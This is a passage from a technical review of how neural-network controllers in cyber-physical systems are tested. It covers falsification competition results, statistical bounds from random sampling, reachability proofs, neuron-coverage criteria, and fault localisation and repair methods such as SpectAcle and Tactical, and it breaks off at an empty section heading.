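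The tools' scores are hard to compare too. FlexiFal's team used trial and error to find the smallest initial data set, and the smallest value of another setting, that still produced a violation. That makes its perfect scores less impressive than Ψ-TaLiRo's five out of ten on AT1, which shared a budget with nine other requirements. The table has no CRLFal or FlexiFal results for the neural requirements. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner.

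Changes between editions make trends equally hard to interpret. In 2026, four tools falsified the F-16 in all ten attempts, averaging between 46 and 389 simulations. In 2020, S-TaLiRo succeeded in only 7 of 50 attempts and Breach in one. The larger budget must explain some of this improvement, and the validator can't confirm the new results.

The organisers could make the competition more informative about neural controllers by including one plant in two versions, one with a neural controller and one with a PID controller. The condenser is the natural choice, since Song and colleagues have already released a PID version. Teams could run the same search settings on both versions, with the same steam input and pressure band. They would also need to tune the PID controller until random sampling rarely made it fail.

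## Checking whether a missed failure was there to find

The 2026 tools may have failed to falsify the steam condenser because they missed a violation or because there was none. According to *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020), a big problem with optimisation-based falsification is that a failed search yields so little information. Testers can learn more by bounding how much of the input space could still fail, proving that none of it does, or trying the same search on a model with known failures.

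### What random samples rule out

Suppose a tester simulates 300 independent random inputs and all of them pass. If a share $p$ of the input space fails, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the input space fails. For $n$ samples, this upper bound is approximately $3/n$.

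A set of 300 samples can easily miss rare failures, since it has only about a 26% chance of hitting a region that covers 0.1% of the space ($1 - 0.999^{300}$). Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples. At the simulation speeds in Song and colleagues' lane-keeping experiment, that would take 50 minutes for the PPO network and seven hours for the MPC controller.

The bound also depends on how the tester describes the inputs. On the competition's magnet benchmark, the random-sampling results imply that about 0.36% of inputs fail in the fixed input format and 2.6% in the free one, although the network and the requirement are the same. Neither figure is the probability that the magnet will fail in use, since real reference signals don't follow a uniform distribution over control points.

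This arithmetic doesn't work for a search that uses earlier scores to choose its next samples, because those samples aren't independent. On the three-neuron fuel controller from the earlier toy example, repeating the slope-following search a thousand times from the same start would give no information about the failure it misses. For the same reason, although some of Song and colleagues' networks went through 36,000 simulations without failing, we can't use 3/36,000 as an upper bound on their failing share.

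If each attempt starts independently, failed attempts put an upper bound on the search's own success rate. When all thirty attempts fail, that rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5%, with 95% confidence. When all ten fail, as in the 2026 competition, the bound is only 26%, so a search that scored zero could still succeed about one time in four. A tester who also wants to bound the controller's failure rate can run 300 random samples before the guided search and calculate that bound from those samples alone.

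### Part-X and the failing volume

Part-X, one of the search algorithms in Ψ-TaLiRo, looks for violations and also estimates how much of the input space fails. In the set-up Khandait and colleagues describe, it starts by simulating 20 inputs, then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness value at untested inputs and how uncertain each prediction is. Part-X classifies a region as satisfying the requirement if the predictions are confidently positive throughout it, and as violating the requirement if they are confidently negative throughout. It splits any other region in two and simulates more inputs in the parts. After at most 2,000 simulations, it reports lower and upper 95% confidence bounds on the share of the input space that fails.

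The table compares some of Part-X's fixed-format bounds with what the random-sampling results in the same competition imply. Part-X found violations in all ten attempts on every listed requirement except the condenser's.

| Requirement | Controller | Part-X lower bound | Part-X upper bound | Implied by random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC (condenser) | Neural | 0 | 0.0027% | – |
| NN (magnet) | Neural | 0 | 13.6% | about 0.36% |
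| NNx (magnet) | Neural | 0 | 1.2% | about 0.12% |
| AT1 (transmission) | Logic-driven | 0 | 0.056% | under 0.02% |
| AT52 (transmission) | Logic-driven | 0 | 0 | about 1.3% |
| CC2 (line of cars) | Logic-driven | 22.7% | 100% | about 8% |
| AFC27 (fuel control) | Logic-driven | 59% | 72.7% | under 0.02% |

Violations fill at most 0.0027% ($2.7 \times 10^{-5}$) of the space for the condenser, about a twentieth of the upper bound for AT1, the transmission's speed limit. A small share does little to protect a controller from a guided search, so the condenser's lower figure is less reassuring about the network than it looks. On AT1, Part-X found violations after 31 simulations on average. If those violations fill at most 0.056% of the space, 31 random draws would find one less than 2% of the time.

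The condenser's bound also depends heavily on the Gaussian process. If all 20,000 simulations (ten attempts of 2,000 each) had been independent random samples without a violation, they would give a bound of 0.015%, more than five times as high. The condenser's tighter bound relies on predictions about inputs that nobody simulated. Khandait and colleagues say that Part-X assumes only that the robustness value is locally continuous. The three-neuron controller's narrow dip meets that assumption, but a Gaussian process could still miss it.

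The other rows give more reason for caution. Part-X reported an upper bound of zero on the failing share for four logic-driven requirements in the fixed format, yet at least one tool found a violation of each. For two of these, AT52 and CCx (a requirement on the gaps in the line of cars), Part-X itself found violations in every attempt. On AFC27, it put the failing share above 59%, while random sampling found no violations in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The validator confirmed none of Part-X's violations on that requirement, so the set-ups may have differed. The bounds for the magnet, however, contain the random-sampling estimates. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse the bounds in depth. The condenser's bound is at best weak evidence that the network is safe.

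Even a correct bound of 0.0027% would allow a failure that occurs whenever each steam value lies in a particular 59% of its range, because the condenser's fixed-format input has 20 such values and $0.59^{20}$ is about 0.0026%. In the free format, Part-X reported an upper bound of zero, although other tools had found violations in that version in 2020 and 2025. The Part-X team chose its own smooth input signals, so the zero can apply only to signals of that shape.

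### Enclosing every possible run

A proof must cover all inputs, including those between the samples. No algorithm can provide one for every system, because whether such a system satisfies its specification is undecidable in general, as *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) points out. But a proof may be possible for a particular controller over a few seconds.

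The usual method is reachability analysis. A tool starts with a set of starting states, such as every gap between 79 and 100 metres, rather than simulating one. It calculates a set that contains every action the network could take from those states, then a set that contains every state the plant could be in when the controller next acts, and repeats this until the time limit. If none of the sets of plant states includes an unsafe state, no run from the starting set can reach one within the time limit.

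These sets can be calculated exactly for ReLU networks, but the number of pieces that make them up can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (Tran and Xiang, 2020, *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*). Most tools therefore use larger, simpler sets that are certain to contain the true ones. A safety proof that uses these larger sets is still valid, but if they include an unsafe state, either the controller is unsafe or the sets may be too large.

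The excess size accumulates in a closed loop. Suppose a position error $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the network commands $u = -0.5x$, and the next error is $x + u$. The true error halves at every step. A tool that calculates the range of $u$ separately gets −0.5 to 0.5, and adding this to the range of $x$ gives −1.5 to 1.5 for the next error. This includes the case $x = 1$ with $u = 0.5$, which can't happen. After ten steps, the tool's range is ±58, while the true range is ±0.001. For this reason, simply combining a tool for plants with a tool for networks leads to severe overestimation, as *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) warns.

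Better tools preserve the link between the state and the action. They might show that $u$ is always within 0.05 of $-0.5x$, where the 0.05 allows for the network's curvature. The half-width $r$ of the range then becomes $0.5r + 0.05$ at each step and settles at 0.1, which is still too large but no longer grows without bound. Another remedy is to split the starting set into small boxes and analyse each separately.

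Verisig, an early tool, could analyze a neural network with a method built for hybrid systems. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, satisfies the differential equation $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, so Verisig can rewrite a network of sigmoid neurons as a hybrid system. It then connects this system to the plant and runs an existing reachability tool on the result. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes the first competition for neural-network control systems, which had three tools, including Verisig, and five benchmarks. This category runs alongside the falsification competition.

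### What the tools proved in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. It covers four tools and 12 benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several versions with different controllers or starting conditions, so there are 23 instances in all. The table shows how many instances each tool reported a result for.

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Undecided |
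|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Together, the tools verified 14 instances over the full set of starting states, falsified seven, and left two open. One of CORA's 14 covers only a smaller starting set. Every network had fewer than 1,000 neurons and at most five hidden layers. The time limits ranged from 0.4 to 40 seconds, and the number of control steps matters as much as the time.

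| Benchmark | Hidden layers | Time limit | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | 50 | Verified by all four tools |
| Unicycle | 1 of 500 | 10 s | 50 | Verified by three |
| Quadrotor | 3 of 64 | 5 s | 50 | Verified by two |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 | 40 s | 40 | Open |

These proofs have quickly become routine. On the cruise-control benchmark, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues needed 305 seconds in 2019 to verify a network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, while each of the 2026 tools took less than four seconds (on different hardware). But the proof covers only one manoeuvre, in which the lead car brakes with a constant command of −2 and the starting positions and speeds vary within narrow ranges. In Song and colleagues' falsification experiment, the search could vary the lead car's acceleration throughout a 50-second drive, so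 the proof doesn't establish whether such a search missed a failure.

Spacecraft docking has the opposite problem. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time", so it couldn't determine whether the controller meets the safety requirement. JuliaReach proved the requirement only when the range of starting velocities was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety requirement, since the plant and the network are comparatively simple. The other open benchmark is a pole balanced on a cart, where the network acts every 0.02 seconds, making 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA verified it only when all four starting ranges were cut to 40% of their width, which leaves $0.4^4$, or under 3%, of the original volume of starting states.

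Whether a result is undecided often depends on the tool. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only from a starting set 100 times narrower in six of its dimensions, whereas CORA verified the full set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also verified the full set, by splitting it into 1,024 boxes, but took almost an hour. The result can also depend on how the network was trained. The navigation benchmark has two networks with the same architecture, one of them trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA verified the more robust network in about two seconds and the ordinary one in almost seven minutes.

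The seven falsified instances suggest that simple searches can find failures in neural-network controllers. CROWN-Reach found the violations in the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark by random simulation. A double pendulum and an airplane both failed when the run started at the highest value in every dimension, which is the kind of extreme input that Breach tries first. Finding these failures did not require a method designed for neural controllers.

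Proofs can also be about a slightly different system. immrax treats the network as acting continuously, although the benchmarks hold each action until the next control step. It reported a violation for the single pendulum, which the other three tools verified. Both verdicts may be correct for their respective loops. (For attitude control, immrax's table and text in the report contradict each other.)

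Progress has slowed on this set of benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) still reported year-over-year improvement and speed-ups of up to ten times. Sasaki and colleagues found the 2026 verdicts essentially unchanged from 2025, although JuliaReach became faster. The benchmarks use feedforward networks, so they don't include the condenser's recurrent network. They also include nothing close to the DDPG fuel-control network that all of Song and colleagues' searches failed to falsify. A proof for that network would have to enclose the effects of every allowed throttle signal over 30 seconds.

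### Models with planted answers

A tester can also build a model for which the right answer is known, then check whether the search finds it. Yan and colleagues' FalBenchGen, published in 2025, generates such models automatically. According to Khandait and colleagues, it trains each model on input and output traces that satisfy a chosen STL formula. For example, a designer could plant a failure by choosing a formula that makes the output rise above 20 whenever the input stays above 0.9 for the first six seconds. A search for outputs above 20 should then find one.

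Five of these models, SB1 to SB5, were in the 2026 falsification competition. SB1 requires the output to stay below 20 for 24 seconds. SB3 requires the output to stay above −10 from second 18 to second 24 if it exceeds 10 at some point between seconds 6 and 12. The inputs range from 0 to 1 and can change at most every six seconds, so each attempt involves choosing only four or eight numbers if the changes are evenly spaced. The table lists how many of ten attempts succeeded for each method with a result, from lowest to highest.

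| Model | Successful attempts by method |
|---|---|
| SB1 | 0, 0, 3 |
| SB2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| SB3 | 1, 5, 8, 10 |
| SB4 | 6, 6, 10 |
| SB5 | 0, 4, 10, 10 |

On SB5, one method found a violation in all ten attempts, taking nine simulations on average, while another never found one. The validator doesn't support these models yet, so it can't confirm the violations. If they are real, the second method missed a failure that was there to find, and a small search space evidently doesn't make a search reliable.

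A planted answer should be most useful for SB2, because no method found a violation there. But the competition report doesn't specify whether the formula used in training was the requirement itself or one that forces some inputs to violate it. If it was the requirement, SB2 behaved as intended, and the violations in the other four models come from imperfect training. If the formula planted a failure, either every method missed it or training failed to reproduce it. In either case, somebody has to check the planted answer, because training fits a model to its traces only approximately.

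That check looks feasible for SB2. The model appears to have a single input signal, defined by four numbers. Trying every combination in steps of 0.1 would take $11^4 = 14{,}641$ simulations, slightly fewer than one tool is allowed across its ten attempts. The search would miss only failures that fit between the grid points.

These models don't much resemble a network controlling a plant. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes each as an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a recurrent network) trained on a synthetic dataset designed for a specific safety property. The network computes the system's output directly, replacing both controller and plant. Its output can depend on earlier inputs, but no physical system responds to its actions, and no inertia smooths out a brief mistake. Results on SB1 to SB5 are evidence about how well searches handle functions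 computed by networks, but those functions are only part of what makes a closed loop hard to test.

A closer test would plant the failure in a real controller. A researcher could retrain a cruise-control network not to brake within a narrow range of gaps and speeds, then add the same fault to the MPC version with an if-statement. The researcher would start simulations inside that range to confirm that both controllers fail there, and would also need one input that brings each car into the range from a normal start. Every unsuccessful search would then be a miss, and the researcher could compare the two controllers' miss rates directly.

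## Code coverage and fault localisation applied to neurons

Researchers who plant a fault in a network know which weight they changed, so they can also use the fault to test methods that look inside the controller. Two such methods come from ordinary software testing. Code coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has exercised, and fault localisation ranks the parts of a program by how likely they are to have caused a failure. Researchers have adapted both to neural controllers by treating neurons, or the weights between them, as program statements. The adapted fault localisation finds planted faults more often than chance would. It is less clear that covering neurons helps a search more than covering the space of inputs.

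### Covering a braking rule

Suppose a rule-based cruise controller brakes hard if the gap is too small (A) and shrinking (B), or if a collision alarm sounds (C):

$$\text{if } (A \text{ and } B) \text{ or } C, \text{ brake hard}$$

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. One test with A and B true is enough, because it runs both the check and the braking command. Branch coverage needs a second test, because the decision must come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the NASA rule that checks each condition on its own, takes four tests here.

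| Test | A: gap too small | B: gap shrinking | C: alarm | Brake hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair.

Suppose the programmer typed "A or B" by mistake. A tester aiming for branch coverage might choose test 1 and a test where all three conditions are false. The faulty rule gives the right answer on both. It fails test 2, where it brakes hard because a safe gap is shrinking, so MC/DC catches the mistake.

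None of these measures is any use on a network. The code of a simple neural controller looks roughly like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each neuron in the layer:
        total  = bias + sum of (weight × input)
        output = tanh(total)
```

One control step runs every line of a neural-network controller's code, and no decision in the code depends on the measurements, so there is nothing for branch coverage or MC/DC to count. The weights are numbers that the code reads, so the code can be correct even when a weight is badly trained.

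### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* as a replacement for code coverage. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The idea is that a neuron that has never been active is like a statement that has never run, because nobody has seen what either one does.

Neuron coverage is easy to satisfy, since a few inputs from the training data can be enough to reach 100%. The three-neuron fuel controller from the earlier toy example shows how full coverage can miss a failure. Its neurons have positive outputs when the throttle opening is above 69, 22 and 23 respectively. With a threshold of zero, a single test at full throttle activates all three. But the controller's narrow failure lies between 22 and 23, where only the second neuron is active.

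A stricter criterion would therefore have to cover combinations of neurons, but the number of possible on-off patterns grows very quickly. Three neurons have eight patterns, while 45 neurons, a typical size in the experiments below, have about 35 trillion. Many of these patterns can never occur, but finding which ones is as hard as counting the network's linear regions. Researchers have also proposed neuron versions of MC/DC, which are based on how the neurons in one layer affect those in the next.

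### Coverage over time

Neuron coverage was designed for networks that make one decision at a time, but a controller makes hundreds in a single drive. In *FalsifAI* (2023), Zhang, Lyu and colleagues therefore proposed eight criteria based on each neuron's output over time. The following example shows a layer of three neurons, P, Q and R, during two seconds of driving.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
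|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of P | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Output of Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Output of R | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The next table shows the eight criteria applied with a threshold of 0.5, an interval of one second and $k = 1$, so only the largest output in the layer counts for the two "top-k" criteria.

| Criterion | A neuron is active if its output | Active neurons |
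|---|---|---|
| Instant | exceeds 0.5 at some moment | P, Q |
| Instant top-k | is the largest in the layer at some moment | P, Q |
| Sustained | stays above 0.5 for one second | Q |
| Sustained top-k | stays the largest in the layer for one second | None |
| Positive differential | rises by more than 0.5 within one second | P |
| Negative differential | falls by more than 0.5 within one second | None |
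| Monotonic increase | keeps rising for one second | P |
| Monotonic decrease | keeps falling for one second | R |

Coverage is again the share of active neurons, so this drive scores two thirds on the instant criterion and one third on the sustained one. The criteria are meant to capture different kinds of control. For example, a sustained high output from a neuron may correspond to holding the brakes on, and a sudden rise to starting to brake.

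FalsifAI uses coverage to decide where a falsification search should look when the robustness value stops falling. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes it as two nested loops. The outer loop takes input signals from a queue, and the inner loop tries neighbours of each signal, looking for one with a lower robustness value. If a signal doesn't lower the value but increases coverage, FalsifAI keeps it in the queue as a later starting point, whereas an ordinary search would discard it. The signal made the network do something new, which may lead to a failure that the robustness values didn't indicate.

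This helps only when the failure involves neuron behaviour that the criterion can detect. On the three-neuron fuel controller, the instant criterion with a threshold of zero reaches 100% as soon as the search tries an opening above 69. After that, no input can raise coverage, and the search is no closer to the failure near 22.5.

### What the FalsifAI experiment compared

Zhang and colleagues tested FalsifAI on three control tasks: cruise control, engine fuel control and a DC-to-DC power converter. The tests covered six requirements and 18 trained networks in more than 12,000 runs. According to their summary, FalsifAI significantly outperformed two existing falsification approaches, apparently Breach and S-TaLiRo.

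The more useful comparison is with Fal_Inp, a version guided by coverage of the input space instead of coverage of neurons. It favours input signals unlike those it has already tried. Zhang and colleagues found that the neuron criteria gave better guidance overall, but that FalsifAI was not always better than Fal_Inp. Some of FalsifAI's advantage over the existing tools therefore probably comes from exploring more widely, which doesn't require access to the network.

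A search guided by input coverage is a black-box method that could run unchanged on a PID or MPC controller. If it finds most of what FalsifAI finds, then the existing tools' main problem on these networks is too little exploration, which could be a problem on logic-driven controllers too. The experiment doesn't show whether it is, because all 18 controllers were networks. Running Breach and Fal_Inp on the original controllers of the same plants would settle the question.

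Some researchers who work on such systems also doubt the value of neuron coverage. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report from a research seminar that testing based mainly on neural coverage, model accuracy or input diversity gives only limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. Lei Ma, who worked on FalsifAI, is a co-author. This is a position, not an experimental result, and the paper is mostly about much larger models for perception and planning. But the argument also applies to a small cruise controller, because 100% coverage shows that every neuron has been active, not that the controller keeps the required distance between two cars.

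This objection applies less to FalsifAI than to neuron coverage alone, because FalsifAI still uses the robustness value to identify failures and uses coverage only to guide which inputs it tries. A poor coverage criterion wastes simulations, but it can't lead a tester to call an unsafe controller safe unless the tester stops testing because coverage is high.

### Finding the faulty part

Once a search finds a violation, a developer has to fix the controller. Developers fixing ordinary programs often use spectrum-based fault localisation. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes how this method compares passing and failing runs of a program and gives the developer a ranked list of suspicious statements to inspect. A statement that runs in most failing tests and few passing ones ranks near the top.

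Several formulas can turn these counts into a score. The Ochiai score is

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_f}{\sqrt{(a_f + n_f)(a_f + a_p)}}$$

where $a_f$ and $a_p$ are the numbers of failing and passing runs in which the statement was active, and $n_f$ is the number of failing runs in which it was not. To apply the formula to a network, replace the statement with a neuron. A neuron that is active in 8 of 10 failing runs and 2 of 90 passing runs scores

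$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{10 \times 10}} = 0.8$$

Another formula, Tarantula, takes the share of failing runs in which the neuron was active and divides it by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of passing runs. The two formulas can give very different results.

| Neuron | Active in failing runs (of 10) | Active in passing runs (of 90) | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
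| Second | 10 | 90 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Tarantula ranks the third neuron first because it was never active in a passing run, although it was active in only one failing run. Ochiai ranks it well below the first neuron.

The method carries over fairly easily to logic-driven controllers. *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites work in which spectrum-based localisation was about as accurate on Simulink models as on ordinary software. In *Search-based Testing for Accurate Fault Localization in CPS* (2022), Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues start from a Simulink model, a formal requirement and a failing test, and use search-based testing to narrow down the fault's location. Both approaches give a result an engineer can read, such as a block with the wrong limit.

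*DeepFault* (2019) applied fault localisation to neural networks by counting how often each neuron was active in correct and incorrect decisions. This requires knowing which decisions were correct. Labelled examples provide this information for an image classifier, but nobody can say whether an acceleration of −1.2 was correct 14 seconds into a drive, because the outcome depends on the whole sequence of commands.

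### SpectAcle

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SpectAcle*, get around this by judging the whole drive. If it violates its requirement, they treat every decision before the start of the violation as suspect, and if it passes, they count all its decisions as evidence of good behaviour.

To rank individual weights by how much they mattered for a decision, SpectAcle computes a "forward impact" for each weight at each time step. This is the weight's share of its neuron's input, multiplied by how strongly the neuron affects the controller's output. Suppose a neuron adds up two weighted inputs, 0.6 and −0.2, and the controller's output changes by 0.4 for each unit of change in the neuron's output. The first weight has a share of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 and an impact of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. The second has an impact of 0.1.

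At each time step, SpectAcle counts the weights with the largest impacts in each layer as active. It adds up these counts over all time steps of all tests and feeds them into a formula such as Ochiai. A failing drive that ends in a violation at second 20 has fewer time steps than a passing drive of 50 seconds, so SpectAcle scales up the failing drive's counts to give both drives the same influence.

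One version of SpectAcle also gives more weight to decisions shortly before the violation. If the violation starts at time $\tau$, a decision at time $t$ gets the weight

$$\Omega(t) = 0.54 - 0.46\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{\tau}\right)$$

which rises from 0.08 at the start of the drive to 1 at the moment of the violation. This version did better in 63% of comparisons and worse in 32%. It lost on all three condenser controllers, possibly because the condenser's requirement applies only from second 30. The pressure could go wrong much earlier, in which case the decisions just before second 30 wouldn't be the ones to blame.

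Any such score measures correlation. In cruise control, the neurons that make the car brake tend to be active when the gap is dangerously small, which is also when violations happen. They can therefore look suspicious even if they are working correctly, as error-handling code can in an ordinary program. SpectAcle also attributes every violation to the controller, so it will flag some of the weights even if the lead car brakes so hard that no controller could keep the safe distance.

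### Judging a ranking without a faulty line

To test whether SpectAcle identifies the faulty weights, Lyu and colleagues needed controllers with known faults. They used a form of mutation testing, in which testers make small deliberate changes to a program and check whether their methods detect them. They started with nine networks that passed all of 100 random tests. The networks control four plants (cruise control, fuel control, the steam condenser and a water tank). One is a recurrent condenser network with 18 weights, apparently the one used in the yearly falsification competition. The others have 50 to 675.

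For each weight, they tried up to 20 random new values and kept a change if the controller then passed between 10% and 90% of the tests. They combined these changes to make controllers with up to five faults. This gave 6,067 faulty controllers, 574 of them with a single fault.

Only about 11% of the weights produced a usable single fault, counting each network once per requirement. In the larger condenser network, 11 of the 675 weights did. The other weight changes broke either too few of the tests or nearly all of them.

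This selection probably makes SpectAcle's task easier. A planted fault stays in the experiment only if changing that weight noticeably affects the drives, and forward impact measures how much a weight affects the output. Faults that come from many slightly wrong weights, each nearly harmless on its own, may be more typical of bad training and harder to find.

The table shows some results for the version that favours late decisions, with the best-performing score formula. Each number is the share of planted faults found, averaged as the tester inspects more of the ranked weights, up to 20%. The simple baseline counts every weight with any impact as active.

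| Controller and requirement | Weights | SpectAcle | Simple baseline | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, larger network, recovery of the gap | 450 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Cruise control, smaller network, recovery of the gap | 200 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Fuel control, larger network, limit on the error | 675 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Water tank, larger network | 450 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
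| Condenser, larger network | 675 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Condenser, recurrent network | 18 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

SpectAcle always beats a random order, by a factor of 1.5 to 6, but the simple baseline outperforms SpectAcle on the larger cruise-control network. Lyu and colleagues say that SpectAcle can detect most of the faults. That is generous for the cruise controllers, where a tester would have to inspect many weights to find them.

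Most of the listed weights are also not faulty. On the larger fuel controller, with the limit on the error as the requirement, an average of 97% of the listed weights were unchanged. Even a perfect ranking would have scored 91% on this measure, because the list contains 135 weights (20% of 675) and no controller had more than five faults. A programmer can often recognise a bug by reading through 135 statements, but a tester can't tell from a weight's value whether it is wrong, and has to change it and rerun the tests to find out whether it matters.

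The ranking itself took only about nine minutes on average, with five spent running the 100 tests and four computing the scores.

### Scoring neurons with the FalsifAI criteria

A second method, by many of the same researchers, uses FalsifAI's coverage criteria to localise faults. *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Tactical, a tool that ranks whole neurons. A neuron counts as active if it meets one of the eight criteria at any point in a passing test, or before the violation in a failing one. The rest works as in the Ochiai example above, with one count per test.

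They tested Tactical on 3,504 faulty controllers for the same four plants, using a fifth of them to choose thresholds and the rest for evaluation. The positive differential criterion, which is based on rises in a neuron's output, did best. It found about twice as many faulty neurons as a random order, averaged over the 12 combinations of network and requirement. The instant criterion came second and monotonic increase third. The two criteria based on falling outputs were among the worst.

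This is indirect evidence about which criteria a coverage-guided search should use. If rising outputs are associated with failures and falling ones mostly aren't, covering falling outputs may waste simulations. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a criterion that helps explain a known failure may not help find an unknown one.

The results also vary widely between controllers. On the larger condenser network, five of the eight criteria did no better than a random order. Three of them had the same score, which suggests that they counted every neuron as active in every run and so gave no basis for ranking. On the smaller cruise-control network with the recovery requirement, the best criterion was only 11% better than random. None of the eight is close to being reliable enough to use as a general measure of coverage.

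The best score formula also differs between the two tools. Tarantula was the best of seven formulas for Tactical and the worst of five for SpectAcle. The plants, the requirements and most of the planted faults are of the same kind, so the difference probably comes from what each tool counts as active. An engineer therefore can't assume that the formula that works best on ordinary code, or in another tool for neural controllers, will work.

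Nearly all the networks in these experiments learned to imitate a traditional controller. For example, Lyu and colleagues ran the original cruise controller on 10,000 random input signals and trained networks to reproduce its commands. Song and colleagues' networks instead learned by trial and error and may spread their behaviour over neurons differently, so both localisation results provide little evidence about them.

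### Repairing the weights

A ranking is useful if it makes the controller easier to fix. Lyu and colleagues tested this with a search-based repair method that adjusts only the suspicious weights. It keeps a population of candidate controllers, each with different values for those weights, and favours the ones that pass more tests. They ran it with SpectAcle's rankings on 12 faulty controllers. The table shows how many of the 100 tests each controller passed before and after repair.

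| Plant | One planted fault | Three faults | Five faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 73 → 100 | 11 → 100 | 55 → 100 |
| Fuel control | 47 → 100 | 21 → 100 | 53 → 82 |
| Steam condenser | 16 → 100 | 74 → 100 | 82 → 100 |
| Water tank | 68 → 100 | 64 → 100 | 44 → 100 |

Eleven of the 12 controllers passed every test after the repair, but the experimental setup helped the method a lot. For each controller, Lyu and colleagues chose the SpectAcle settings that put all the planted faults into the shortest list. Someone with a real faulty controller couldn't choose settings this way because they wouldn't know where the faults were. The table also has no comparison with repairing randomly chosen weights. A network with hundreds of weights may have many ways to compensate for one bad value, so some of these repairs might have worked without any localisation.

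A bigger problem is that the same 100 tests were used to locate the faults, guide the repair and measure its success. For 100 fresh random tests, the $3/n$ bound on the failing share would be about 3%, but it doesn't apply here because the repair search selected the weights for passing these tests. The repaired controllers may well be much better than the faulty ones, but showing this would require a new set of random tests, followed by a falsification search.

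Tactical's repair test avoids some of these objections. Besides 12 controllers with planted faults, it included six networks that had trained badly and passed between 53% and 89% of their tests. Nobody knew which neurons were at fault, and Lyu and colleagues fixed the criterion and the score formula in advance. After the repair, all 18 controllers passed all their tests. This is the best evidence so far that the method works on realistic faults, although they again measured success on the tests that had guided the repair.

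The repair search also uses only one requirement at a time. The cruise controller has two. The first is to keep a safe distance and stay under a speed limit, and the second is to recover within five seconds when the gap gets close to its limit. A repair guided by the first could easily break the second, for instance by making the car brake later and harder. The search doesn't prevent this, so a tester would have to check every other requirement after each repair or include them all in the score.

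That precaution matters more for a network than for a rule. Correcting "A or B" to "A and B" in the braking rule changes the outcome for two of the eight combinations of conditions, and a tester can list them. Changing one weight in a tanh network can change the command slightly in almost every state, and the closed loop can turn these slight changes into large ones.

Repair also takes a lot of computation. The search used with SpectAcle had a population of 50 and ran for 50 generations, so it tested about 2,500 candidate controllers in 100 simulations each. At five minutes per 100 simulations, one repair would take about nine days without parallel computing. Retraining the network on the failing cases might be quicker, but it would change far more weights and need the same checks afterwards.

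Other methods look for the faulty behaviour instead of the faulty weights. *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) tries to identify which input-output behaviours of the learned component caused the violation. *Ranking Policy Decisions*, by Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, applies statistical fault localisation to a policy's decisions, on the assumption that only a few of them are better than a simple default action. For a cruise controller, the default could be to hold the current speed, and the method would rank situations by how much departing from it matters. The method treats the policy as a black box, so it could also run on a PID or MPC controller. Engineers would also find a decision such as "accelerate when the gap is 35 metres" much easier to discuss in a review than the weight between two neurons.

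## Searches that use gradients or a simpler stand-in for the controller

Researchers have adapted falsification to neural controllers in two main ways. Gradient methods calculate which change to the input would move the system towards a violation. Stand-in methods replace the network with something simpler during the search, then check any failures on the real system. Both have found failures that ordinary searches missed. But similar methods also help on logic-driven controllers, so these results don't show that the ordinary searches failed because the controller was a neural network.

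### Gradients through the closed loop

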